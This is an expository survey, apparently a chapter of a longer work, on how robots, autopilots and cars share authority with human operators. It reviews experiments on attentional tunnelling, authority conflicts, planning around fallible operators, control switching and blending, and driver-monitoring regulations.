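In general, the controller first looks for a new plan that leaves everyone's rights unchanged. If there is none, it looks for one that transfers authority. It gives up goals only if that fails too. The operator therefore keeps control as long as the robot can adapt its own plan.

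The controller treats a broken sensor and a dangerous turn of the joystick alike, as the loss of something the plan needs. It does not have to decide whether the operator has made an error. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, give reasons to avoid that judgement. An error is a departure from a norm or procedure, but designers have not always spelled these out, and experienced operators sometimes depart from a procedure to work more safely. Operators also correct most of their own errors. A conflict, by contrast, exists whenever an agent cannot reach a goal that matters, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

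However, the controller relies on the robot's perception of its surroundings. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, the controller registers a destruction conflict and takes the steering from an operator who was driving correctly. Mercier and colleagues left the criteria for gaining or losing authority, which they call "meta-authority", to future experiments. Their model lets a designer state precisely which agent prevails in a given situation, but the designer still has to choose that agent.

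### The low-battery experiments

The researchers tested one part of this design at ISAE with a real ground robot. Participants sat in a closed room and saw the robot's surroundings only through its camera. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target, a black metal object with red stripes and a short message on each side. When it got close, the participant took manual control to compare the two messages, which were readable only from within 1.5 metres. An experimenter then triggered a low-battery event, and the robot started back to base.

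Three on-screen alerts signaled the change: the battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator flashed "supervised" instead of "manual", and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The participant could still override the robot by moving the joystick, but the robot headed for base again whenever they let go. This was the competition state, and the robot did not try to resolve it.

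In the 2010 paper by Mercier and colleagues, 10 of 14 operators kept trying to identify the target. The other four understood after 6 to 35 seconds that the robot was driving and why. The researchers had expected attentional tunnelling, in which a person fixates on one task or display so strongly that they miss alarms elsewhere. Eye-tracking supports this only in part. Three of the ten who persisted looked at none of the alerts, but the other seven looked at one or two without understanding the situation. All four who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other alert. The word "supervised" shows that the robot is driving, but operators need the battery icon to know why.

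#### Taking the picture away

Another alarm may not help operators who overlook alarms because they cannot shift their attention from a task. The researchers instead used a cognitive countermeasure, which briefly removes the information that holds the operator's attention and replaces it with an explanation. In a second test with 12 people, the camera picture disappeared for four seconds and the screen showed "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Ten gave control back at once. One took 26 seconds and another kept driving for the full 50 seconds allowed. Both said they had understood the message but thought the battery would last.

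*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) describes the countermeasure more exactly. The robot stood still while the picture vanished for one second, the message replaced it for three, and the picture returned with the message over it for another three.

The published counts vary:

| Account | Operators who persisted with ordinary alerts | Operators who gave control back after the countermeasure |
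|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 12 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2011 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Tessier and Dehais, 2012 | 9 of 13 | 9 of 11 |

These are probably not three independent experiments. Tessier and Dehais refer readers to the other papers for details of the same tests, and in every account four operators coped with the ordinary alerts. The second 2012 paper, on cognitive conflict, also reports 9 of 13, and its participants' average age is what the 2011 control group's would be if one person of about 23 were added. The differences seem to come mostly from which participants the researchers included. In 2011 they explained one such exclusion, a person in the countermeasure group whose eye-tracking had failed.

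#### How strong the evidence is

According to the 2011 paper, the researchers randomly assigned 23 people to either the countermeasure or a control group that received the ordinary alerts. Neither the 2010 paper nor the overview by Tessier and Dehais describes a randomised control group, and the 2010 paper presents the two conditions as a first and a second experiment. If both papers describe the same participants, one of the descriptions must be incomplete.

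Four of the 12 people with ordinary alerts gave control back, compared with ten of the 11 with the countermeasure. If the assignment was random, this difference is unlikely to be a fluke, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the countermeasure had no effect. For this one fault, h fell from about 0.67 to 0.09. These values are very uncertain with so few people, and the 95% interval for the share of operators with ordinary alerts who would persist runs from about 35% to 90%.

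It is less clear why the countermeasure worked, because it did three things that the ordinary alerts did not. It removed the picture, gave the reason in plain words where the participant was already looking, and stopped the robot. A third group that saw the same message over an uninterrupted picture would have shown whether removing the picture was necessary. In the 2010 account, seven people saw an alert but did not understand it, which suggests that the clear explanation might account for much of the countermeasure's effect.

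The eye and heart measurements offer uncertain additional support, because some of the difference between the groups may reflect who was still driving. After the battery event, people with ordinary alerts spent 91% of their time looking at the camera picture, against 60% in the countermeasure group. Their heart rates were about 11 beats a minute above resting level, against fewer than two in the countermeasure group. A participant who has handed back the steering no longer needs to watch the picture and has less reason to be tense.

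The battery failure was also staged, and it was the only fault in the scenario that could cause an authority conflict. Participants knew it might happen, had practised for it shortly before, and had instructions to let the robot return immediately. Operators who met it unprepared, after months without a fault, might do worse. On the other hand, the researchers counted anyone who kept driving as wrong, including those who understood the situation and judged they had time to finish. In a real mission, a few more seconds at the target might have been worth the risk. An authority controller that treats every refusal as tunnelling would overrule operators who are acting on information it lacks.

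The experiments did not test the forced transfer of authority in step 5 of the steering example. The countermeasure persuaded operators to let go, but they could still choose to keep driving. Mercier and colleagues acknowledged that whether people would accept or fight a robot that takes the steering from them remained an open question.

### Detecting attentional tunnelling

In these tests, the countermeasure came at the moment the battery event began, for everyone in that group. A robot in service would need to recognise which operators required it, since many would notice the alerts anyway. Tessier and Dehais describe a first attempt to do this from recorded data, using five measures:

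- the share of time the operator spent looking at the camera picture
- the number of different areas of the screen they looked at within a set period
- the number of times their gaze moved from one area to another in that period
- their heart rate
- how much their heart rate varied

The researchers combined the three gaze measures into a score for focus and the two heart measures into a score for cardiac stress. They then combined these into a score for attentional tunnelling. They used expert-written fuzzy rules, which treat a condition such as "highly focused" as true to some degree between 0 and 1. The result appeared as a green, yellow or red alert level.

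Tessier and Dehais show results for two people. One never understood the conflict, and that person's alert level rose to red during manual driving and stayed there. The other understood it, and that person's level fell to yellow about five seconds after the conflict ended and to green about five seconds later. The researchers consider both results consistent with their observations. However, the second person's level had also turned red during manual driving, before the battery event, so the score could not be used to distinguish the two people when the distinction mattered most to the robot's decision.

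*Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) uses the psychologist Christopher Wickens's definition of tunnelling as attending to something for longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting everything else. The identification task required close attention to the camera picture until the battery ran low. Gaze and heart rate can therefore show how hard someone is concentrating, but not whether they should be looking elsewhere. The robot has to combine these measurements with its own information that something important has changed, which is how Tessier and Dehais intended the full system to work.

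Heart rate is less useful than gaze. In the 2011 paper, Dehais and colleagues judged it of limited use for real-time detection because emotion affects it, it varies considerably between people, and changes are hard to detect over short periods. Eye-tracking also shows where on the screen the operator is stuck, so the robot can select what to remove.

Even before the battery event, the four people who coped with the ordinary alerts had lower heart rates and looked at more of the screen. If this difference held up, a robot could identify vulnerable operators in advance. But because the group had only four people, Dehais and colleagues ran no statistical tests on it, and they acknowledged that chance could partly explain who persisted.

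The gaze measures also require someone to divide the screen into areas, which ties the detector to one interface. Regis and colleagues tried to avoid this by analysing how the eyes moved, regardless of what they were looking at. They reused the recordings from the 2011 experiment and labelled each moment as a blink, a rapid movement, or one of three lengths of fixation. After the battery event, people with ordinary alerts moved their eyes more slowly on average than people who received the countermeasure, and the two groups also differed in their pattern of shorter fixations.

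Regis and colleagues interpret these differences as signs of tunnelling. But they compared people who received the countermeasure with people who received ordinary alerts, and the second group included some who had coped. The countermeasure also changed what was on the screen, which would make anyone's eyes move. A fairer test would compare people who did and did not tunnel while looking at the same display. *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot’s Gaze Direction as a Marker of Visual Tunneling* (2019) describes a later experiment in which 13 people did a simulated piloting task designed to produce different workloads. It examines whether the way gaze patterns repeat across time scales can reveal a pilot's mental state.

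### When to interrupt an operator

The idea of removing information came from aviation. *GHOST*, by Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, had proposed tracking a pilot's activity, detecting conflicts in it and then sending a countermeasure. In the paper's simulator experiment, two of the 13 pilots who received countermeasures deliberately continued to land although they knew the danger. They were persevering, which means sticking with a goal after it has stopped making sense, rather than tunnelling, since they had the information. A clearer display would help such pilots less.

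A countermeasure can also cause an accident, because it removes the picture an operator may be steering by. An aircraft cannot stop for seven seconds as the robot did. In the earlier notation, a badly timed countermeasure lowers h but raises c. Dehais and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and the hazard is serious, such as an imminent collision. They suggest it would suit head-up displays, which project information into the pilot's forward view, because pilots can find the same information on other instruments.

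The researchers planned to repeat the robot experiment indoors with more people and a wider range of conflicts, but no independent laboratory seems to have repeated it. Work on countermeasures continued in Toulouse. *Red Alert*, a 2020 paper by Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais in ISAE-SUPAERO's publication list (*flux publications open science*), discusses a countermeasure for attentional tunnelling.

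### Conflicts that neither agent notices

In the battery experiments, the robot displayed what it was doing, but some authority conflicts start with a change that the operator has no good way to see. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais describe one such conflict, which occurred by accident in July 2011 during a test of Onera's Ressac, an unmanned aircraft that takes off and lands vertically.

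Ressac was flying itself to the first of three waypoints when it began to rain. A safety pilot took manual control to land it and unintentionally flew over that waypoint. The software recorded the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase of the plan. The operators' procedure did not, because it could advance only while the aircraft was flying itself. When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed control back, and Ressac headed for the second waypoint. The people on the ground expected it to continue to the first, so they thought it had failed and began to panic. The test team included about a dozen people besides the pilots, and none of them interpreted the behaviour correctly.

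Both agents had acted reasonably, and both takeovers had worked. The failure came from the information each agent had when control returned to the robot. Pizziol and colleagues represent this with one token for the machine's state and another for what the operator can be expected to know. If the machine changes state without the operator noticing, only the machine's token moves. A later transition that needs both tokens in matching places then cannot fire, so the net is blocked. An analyst can search a design for such blocked transitions without imagining every possible misunderstanding.

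Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested whether conflicts found in this way cause trouble in practice. They designed an autopilot based on several real ones and, by analysing its Petri net, identified three automatic changes that would leave the pilot mistaken about what the autopilot was doing. Ten light-aircraft pilots then encountered these changes in a flight simulator. A conflict counted as solved if the pilot stayed close enough to the assigned altitude or descent path.

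| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Pilots who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid excessive speed, after an instruction to level off below another aircraft | 9 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, so the aircraft would climb past its assigned altitude | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent, because its speed protection clashed with the target altitude | 9 | 1 |

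The researchers told the pilots that they would face abnormal situations, taught them the autopilot's logic until they could recite it, and had them practise recovering from all three conflicts. Most still failed to solve two of the three. In the conflict with the other aircraft, the pilots who failed said that they had been busy programming the autopilot and had not noticed the change or the climb. In the interrupted descent, only one pilot claimed to have understood the autopilot, and the others thought it had broken down.

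Pilots did better when the autopilot disconnected, because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their assigned altitude. Even so, half of them took more than 18 seconds to fix a problem that needed one button press. The overspeed alarm had suppressed the disconnection alarm. *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, 2005) describes a real flight on which the same thing had happened. The crew dealt with the overspeed but did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected.

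The experiment supports using the method to find dangerous changes, but the experiment has gaps. The pilots had less experience of automation than airline pilots do. They also all faced the conflicts in the same order, so workload and practice may explain some of the differences between conflicts. The researchers did not test any automatic changes that their analysis had judged safe. They acknowledge that the method may miss conflicts, and that it treats all three conflicts as equally serious even though pilots found some much harder than others.

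Pizziol and colleagues suggest changing the autopilot's logic, explaining its behaviour better on the display, or training pilots to deal with a conflict once an experiment has confirmed it. Changing the logic is the most effective option because it does not depend on the pilot noticing anything, but it is not always possible. No autopilot can fly an aircraft outside the limits it was designed for, so it has to hand over to the pilot there, whether or not the pilot is ready.

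## Planning for an operator who may be wrong or absent

The Toulouse authority controller decides who may steer, and the Petri-net analysis finds automatic changes that an operator is likely to miss. Neither includes the probability that the operator is wrong or away from the desk at a given moment. Other researchers include such probabilities in the robot's planning, so the robot treats an operator's answer as imperfectly reliable evidence, like a sensor reading.

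### The operator in a decision process

Much of this work uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that has to act without knowing exactly what situation it is in. Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming*, set out its parts. For a car that has stopped near a school bus, they might be:

- The states are the situations that may hold: the bus is signalling, or it is not.
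- The actions are what the robot can do: wait, pass, or ask the operator.
- The transition function gives the probability that one state follows another after each action. A bus that is signalling now may have stopped ten seconds later.
- The observations are what the robot can receive, such as camera readings and the operator's answers. The observation function gives the probability of each one in each state.
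- The reward function gives the gain or cost of each action in each state.

The robot never observes the state directly. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action *a* and observation *o*:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s.

The sum over all the old states s gives the predicted probability of each new state after the action. The first factor then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the robot rescales the results so they add up to 1. A policy specifies an action for every possible belief. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. Finding the best policy exactly takes too long for most large problems, so planners approximate it.

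An infallible operator is easy to express in this model. The observation function gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so a single answer overrides whatever the robot believed before. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes earlier models that explicitly assumed an "oracle" who was always available and always right, and for whom every question carried the same penalty.

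### What one answer about a bus is worth

Suppose a robot puts the chance that a bus is signalling at 0.9 and asks its operator, as the Waymo car in Austin did. The operator answers "no". With invented figures, this operator says "no" 5% of the time when a bus is signalling and 98% of the time when it is not. The robot's new belief that the bus is signalling is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.045 / 0.143 ≈ 0.31.

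Although a fairly reliable operator has contradicted the robot, the chance that the bus is signalling is still almost one in three, because the robot had good evidence of this before it asked.

Whether the robot should pass or wait depends on how much harm each could do. If passing a bus that is not signalling does no harm, the expected harm of passing is 0.31 times the harm of passing wrongly. Waiting is therefore better whenever passing wrongly does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as waiting. When the bus is picking up children, the ratio is surely far higher.

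At such a ratio, the robot waits whatever this operator answers, so asking has little point. If the loss from passing wrongly were 100 times the loss from waiting, the robot should pass after a "no" only if the operator wrongly says "no" for at most about one signalling bus in 900. Asking does help at a ratio of two, because the robot then waits after a "yes" and passes after a "no", but it reduces the average loss by only about 5% of the loss from one wait.

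The robot can also keep reconsidering whether to pass. Suppose that each ten seconds of waiting carries a penalty of 1, that passing wrongly carries a penalty of 100, and that a signalling bus has a 20% chance of finishing in any ten seconds. If the robot's belief is b, waiting another ten seconds lowers the expected penalty for passing by 0.2 × 100 × b. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until b falls below 0.05. Starting from 0.31, the robot would wait 90 seconds, even if it received no new evidence. If the penalty for passing wrongly were 10,000, it would wait just under five minutes.

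#### When both look through the same camera

The 5% error rate is for an operator who can see the bus properly. If glare or dirt spoils the camera picture, the operator may miss the lights much more often. The next table is for a hypothetical operator with a poor view, who says "no" to 60% of signalling buses and still says "no" to 98% of buses that are not signalling.

| Operator's view | Chance of a wrong "no" | Robot's belief after "no" | Waiting is better if passing wrongly costs more than |
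|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 0.31 | 3.2 waits |
| 30% chance that it is poor | 21.5% | 0.66 | 1.5 waits |
| Certainly poor | 60% | 0.85 | 1.2 waits |

If the operator has a poor view, their answer barely changes the robot's original estimate of 0.9. That estimate may also be less reliable than it looks if it came from the same picture the operator saw, since a reflection that resembles flashing lights could mislead both of them.

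A second operator may not solve the problem. If a second "no" were independent of the first, the robot's belief would fall from 0.31 to about 0.02. But if the second operator looks at the same picture and makes the same mistakes, the belief should stay at 0.31. A robot that counted the two answers as separate evidence would pass with false confidence. This is the same dependence problem that affects the safety estimates.

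### Silence and wrong answers

The bus example assumes that someone always answers. Rosenthal and colleagues drop this assumption in a model for a robot that moves around a building and may lose track of where it is. People in their offices can tell the robot its location, but do not tell it what to do. The model describes each person by their availability, the chance that they answer, and their accuracy, the chance that an answer is right.

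An operator with an availability of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.95 gives a right answer 85.5% of the time, a wrong answer 4.5% of the time, and no answer the other 10%. In the earlier notation, h would be 0.145 for this operator if the robot depended entirely on the answer. That figure combines missing answers, which the robot can detect and work around, with wrong answers, which it can't distinguish from right ones.

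Even silence can be informative. In the test problem, the robot chooses between two moves. The first has a 75% chance of taking it to place 2 and a 25% chance of taking it to place 3, and the second reverses those chances. The robot cannot tell the places apart, and the action that earns 10 points in one loses 10 in the other. A person at each place can tell the robot where it is, but the robot loses one point per answer. Suppose both people are always right, but the one at place 2 answers 70% of the time and the one at place 3 only 40%.

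A robot that never asks averages 5 points. One that asks averages about 8.0 if it heads for the person who answers less often, and about 6.4 if it heads for the person who answers more often. Heading for the person who answers less often probably puts the robot at place 3, and silence raises the probability that it is there from 75% to 86%, so it can act with some confidence. Heading for the other person probably puts it at place 2, but silence lowers that probability from 75% to 60%.

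The model handles repeated questions sensibly. Unlike a noisy sensor, which gives a fresh reading each time, a person who is asked the same question again usually gives the same answer or stays silent again. If nobody responds, the robot takes the best action that does not involve asking. The model is less realistic in penalizing the robot only for questions that people answer. Unanswered questions also cause delay, for example when a car waits twenty seconds in traffic for a reply that never comes.

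### Planning around a busy operator

A remote operator's availability changes from minute to minute. In *Considering Human's Non-Deterministic Behavior and his Availability State* (Gateau and colleagues, 2016), ten people worked with a team of autonomous vehicles on a simulated search and rescue mission. The vehicles could ask the operator to identify a target, but the operator also had to memorise and report series of digits. An eye-tracker showed where on the screen the operator was looking, and the planner used this to estimate whether the operator was free to help.

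Chanel and colleagues report that operators did better on the memory task when the planner took their gaze into account. The mission score, which the planner was maximising, stayed about the same. When the operator seemed busy, the vehicles identified targets themselves, with a greater risk of error.

The experiment gives the approach modest support. The accuracy figures for both the operator and the vehicles were invented, so the experiment does not show whether the planner asked for help at the right times for safety. The planner also gave no weight to the memory task. Operators improved at it only because the vehicles interrupted them less when they were busy.

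*MOMDP-based target search mission taking into account the human operator's cognitive state* (De Souza, Chanel and Dehais, 2015) models the operator's condition as a hidden state. The planner can send the robot to search or return to base, try to get the operator's attention, or launch a countermeasure against attentional tunnelling. A detector reports whether the operator is tunnelling, and its error rates serve as the observation function. The planner can therefore allow for false alarms and weigh the harm of interrupting an attentive operator against that of leaving a fixated one alone.

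### What the robot does when nobody responds

A planner that accounts for the operator's possible absence still needs something safe to do in the meantime. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) considers systems that can work alone under some conditions but may need a person to finish the task. In a type I system, the planner has no information about what people might do. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot climb stairs and whose plans do not include being carried to another floor. In a type II system, the planner includes human actions and the uncertainty about them. The cleaner could message its owner asking to be carried, and plan for the wait.

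Zilberstein also distinguishes live states, where the robot can still reach its goal (with human help if necessary), from dead ends, where it can't even with help. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode in which it keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for instructions. If its battery ran flat and it couldn't recharge, it would be in a dead end. A type II system is "strong" if, given a particular model of how people behave, it always stays in a safe state until someone acts. That model should include delays and mistakes, so a strong system may have to override an operator whose command would lead to a dead end.

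The guarantee depends on the model of the operator. Zilberstein assumes that people respond eventually, which is not enough if the robot cannot wait indefinitely. Suppose an idle robot's battery lasts three hours, and there is a 10% chance in any hour that nobody answers. If the hours are independent, the battery runs out before anyone answers in one call for help out of 1,000. If nobody answers because the control room has closed for the night, the hours are not independent, and the chance is nearer one in ten. A robot that drives to its charger while it still has the energy can wait as long as the operator takes.

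Zilberstein proposes building such systems with a planner that has two objectives in strict order. It first keeps the robot in a live state and only then looks for the most efficient way to the goal. This helps when the robot has to start moving before it has a complete plan. Zilberstein hypothesizes that a fairly small partial plan can often cover every danger, even if it does not yet reach the goal.

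But a live state can harm other people. A driverless car that stops in the road and waits for help can still reach its destination later, but in the meantime it may block an ambulance. The designer also has to count such states as unsafe, or the planner will treat stopping anywhere as acceptable whenever the operator doesn't respond.

### Switching control when performance drops

A robot can also monitor how well the task is going instead of relying on a detailed model of the operator. If progress falters, the software hands control to the other agent. Researchers at the University of Birmingham tested this in experiments with small wheeled robots.

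Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) began by letting only the operator switch between remote driving and self-driving. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, people took a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one part of the maze, noise added to the robot's laser scanner impaired its self-driving. In another, operators had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object, which impaired their driving. The 23 people with usable data averaged 414 seconds per trip when they could switch, 430 with remote driving alone and 484 with self-driving alone. They averaged 2.4 collisions per trip with remote driving alone and about 0.6 in each of the other two arrangements.

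The operators had switched well enough to benefit from both agents' strengths. But an operator who is overloaded or unconscious may not switch, so the researchers wrote software that could do it too. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, explain how it works:

1. A route planner works out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if the map is right and nothing is in the way.
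2. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error.
3. It smooths the error by adding 6% of the latest value to 94% of the previous average.
4. If the smoothed error is large and the robot is not reversing, the software switches control to the other agent.

The smoothing prevents a brief hesitation from triggering a switch. At the largest possible error, 0.1 metres per second, the average takes about 20 readings to rise from zero past the 0.07 threshold. The researchers chose these settings to match when operators had switched in the earlier experiment. A first version with a simple threshold switched far too often in a pilot test, so they replaced it with fuzzy rules. They also added the exception for reversing, because a driver who backs up is probably trying to get free.

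*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) reports two experiments with the improved version. The first used the same simulated maze and 16 of the same people. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot around a university building to find toy animals that stood for disaster victims, then marked the toys' positions on a floor plan.

| Who could switch control | Simulated robot: average time (seconds) | Real robot: average time (seconds) |
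|---|---|---|
| Nobody (remote driving only) | Not tested | 366 |
| Operator only | 419 | 328 |
| Software only | 392 | Not tested |
| Operator and software | 374 | 350 |

In the simulation, people finished fastest when both they and the software could switch. They also completed the drawing task faster and found the work easier than when they did all the switching themselves. However, they had done the operator-only trips seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on an average trip. It may have helped partly by reassuring people that they could concentrate on the drawings because, as one put it, "at least it will do something meaningful".

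The advantage disappeared with the real robot, where the researchers varied the order of the conditions to rule out practice effects. Operators were significantly faster when they did all the switching themselves than when they could only drive remotely. When the software could switch too, their times did not differ significantly from those in either of the other conditions.

The researchers blame conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled through a narrow gap. The software detected poor progress towards the goal and took over, and the operator immediately took control back. Control switched about 15 times per trip, compared with nine when only the operator could switch it. In the authority model's terms, both agents had a right of preemption, and they competed. Trips with more software switches also took longer, which fits this explanation.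 But the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already doing badly.

The software's main weakness is that it measures poor progress without identifying the cause. It assumes that the other agent can do better, which is wrong if dust on the camera or a weak radio link has impaired both. It also assumes that the operator still wants to reach the original goal. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting the operator's intent and letting the two agents negotiate before control switches.

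Robot navigation has improved since these experiments, so the times are now mostly of historical interest. The conflict does not depend on weak navigation, though, because a robot that drives better could still interrupt an operator who had a good reason to stop. Neither experiment tested an absent or incapacitated operator, which is when software that can take over should be most useful.

### Blending the two agents' commands

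Under blended control, neither agent takes over completely. The robot follows a weighted average of their commands:

command = w × machine's command + (1 − w) × operator's command,

where w lies between 0 and 1. The designer has to decide how to set w. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, use 1 minus the probability that the machine will fail. In their experiment, a robot arm had to put a peg into a hole whose position it knew only roughly. Far from the surface, the machine's weight was close to 1. It fell as the peg approached, reaching one half at the place where the machine expected the surface to be. With the operator's help, the system tolerated more than five times as much error in the hole's position as the machine did alone.

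The formula has the same asymmetry as the older planners. When the machine becomes less reliable, the operator gains influence whether or not they are paying attention. A symmetric formula would use both agents' likely errors. If these are independent and unbiased, the most accurate weighted average weights each agent by the inverse of its error variance. If the machine's typical error were 30 millimetres and the operator's were 10, the machine's weight would be 0.1. If the operator tired and their typical error also grew to 30 millimetres, the machine's weight would rise to 0.5.

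Owan and colleagues extend their formula to several independent kinds of failure by multiplying the failure probabilities together and subtracting the result from 1. This makes sense only if every fault must occur at once for the machine to fail. If any single fault is enough, the formula gives the machine too much weight. Two faults that each have a 50% chance of occurring would give it a weight of 0.75, although the chance of avoiding both is only 0.25.

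Blending can also fail when the agents disagree. If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the robot steers right, the average of their commands may lead into it. The peg-in-hole system had a milder version of this problem. When the two commands were far apart near the hole, the weight swung rapidly back and forth until the researchers smoothed it.

*A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır, 2018) tested blending on a robot with a faulty motion sensor and a weak wireless link. All 14 participants reached their goals without a collision, but blending did not make them significantly faster than manual control. The robot also resisted when operators tried to correct its heading near the goal, which frustrated them.

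The researchers attribute the resistance to a weighting that gives the robot more control near the goal, but their published formula raises the operator's weight as the goal gets closer. A better explanation could be that the formula also reduces the operator's weight as their command diverges from the robot's, reaching zero at a set limit. An operator who sees that the robot is badly wrong and steers hard the other way therefore loses influence when the correction is most needed.

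Some commands have no sensible average. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, give the example of an operator who chooses "up" while the machine chooses "right". They blend the probabilities of the commands instead, so the robot chooses each one with a certain chance. They first learn a model of typical operators from people's behaviour in a simulation. The planner then looks for a blended strategy that meets a safety requirement with at least a specified probability while changing the operator's behaviour as little as possible. In one case, an electric wheelchair has to reach a door without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner. The mathematical guarantee holds only as far as the models match the real room and operator.

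Switching handles an absent operator better than blending does. With blending, if a released joystick sends a speed of zero and w is one half, the robot keeps going at half the speed the machine has chosen. The average doesn't distinguish this zero from a deliberate command to stop. Blending suits an operator who is present and has the same goal as the robot. Switching needs a reliable way to tell an operator who has left from one who has stopped for a reason.

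### How far a robot should trust a person

All these methods work better if the robot knows how reliable its operator is. Research on trust in robotics often studies people's trust in robots instead. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, for example, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) asked 20 operators how much they trusted a simulated robot, and found that trust grew with use when both the operator and the robot could switch control. A robot's trust in a person can be simpler to define, as the probability that the person's answer or action will be right.

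The robot can learn this probability by counting the operator's errors. In the bus example, the 5% error rate might come from 20 signalling buses, of which the operator missed one. If the operator then misses four of the next 20, the estimate rises to 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. A "no" from this operator would now lower the robot's belief from 0.9 to 0.53, instead of 0.31.

Counting requires someone to establish afterwards which answers were right, and a robot at work often has no such check. Rosenthal and colleagues designed an algorithm that instead judges each answer against the robot's own belief about its location. In simulation, it estimated availabilities of 67% and 41% for two people whose true figures were 70% and 40%. But if the robot is confident and wrong about its location, the algorithm lowers its trust in a person who gives the right answer. The robot also cannot always tell who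 failed to respond, so it may count one person's absence against another who was available.

Distrust can also perpetuate itself. In the same simulations, the robot initially assumed that nobody was available. A version that always followed its current best plan learned very slowly, because the plan did not include asking anyone. The researchers' algorithm therefore takes some actions at random to gather information. That is acceptable for a robot lost in a corridor, but a car should not test its operator by acting on a doubtful answer. It could instead ask questions it already has the answers to, or ask while safely parked.

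*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) allows for errors by both the person and the robot. The robot uses a POMDP and adapts to the person during the task. This approach improved the team's performance, and people trusted the robot more and liked it better. Their trust and liking matter because a robot that allows for operator error will sometimes overrule people, who might resent it enough to fight for control, as some did in Birmingham.

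Such an estimate would also help the system in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), which replans from whatever the remote operator reports. The system could then check a doubtful report against the robots' cameras before resuming a task that might hurt someone.

A single score for each operator would still be too crude, because someone who reads street scenes well in daylight may do badly at night or with an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. The robot needs separate estimates for different conditions, though each will be based on fewer answers. A good record over the past month also doesn't show that the operator is awake now.

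## Detecting operator failure and taking over

A machine can check whether an operator can still act by measuring the operator directly or by looking for signs of failure in how the vehicle is moving. If something seems wrong, it can warn the operator and wait for a response. If none comes, it can take control and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The steps differ between cars and aircraft, largely because a car can stop where it is, while an aircraft has to land first.

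### What a car can measure

Older systems estimate a driver's attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel or from the pattern of small steering corrections, which become less frequent and more abrupt as the driver tires. Newer ones add an infrared camera that tracks the driver's head, gaze and eyelids. A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the proportion of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed, usually measured over a minute or more.

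None of these measures shows whether the driver understands the situation. A driver can be asleep with a hand on the wheel, and the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment were looking at the obstacle.

The European Union has required a drowsiness warning in every new car since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. The drowsiness warning must work above 70 km/h and respond by the time the driver reaches level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. The distraction warning sounds when the driver looks down, for example at a phone in their lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds.

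The EU's 2021 regulation sets a lenient test for drowsiness warnings. A system can pass if it detects, on average, just over 40% of the cases in which test drivers are sleepy enough to require a warning.

Published false-alarm rates from everyday driving are scarce, but even a low rate can make most alarms false, because most drivers are awake. Suppose drivers are dangerously drowsy in 1% of ten-minute periods, and a system detects 40% of those periods but also sounds in 2% of the others. In 1,000 periods it would give four correct alarms and about 20 false ones. A driver who has learned that five out of six alarms are false may well ignore the correct one. A more sensitive system would miss fewer drowsy drivers but would usually give more false alarms.

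Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) question whether eye-tracking cameras are reliable enough in all lighting and when pilots wear sunglasses. Their study of airliners with one pilot at the controls, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, also reports that no single instrument can measure every form of incapacity or impairment.

### What a car does when the driver does not respond

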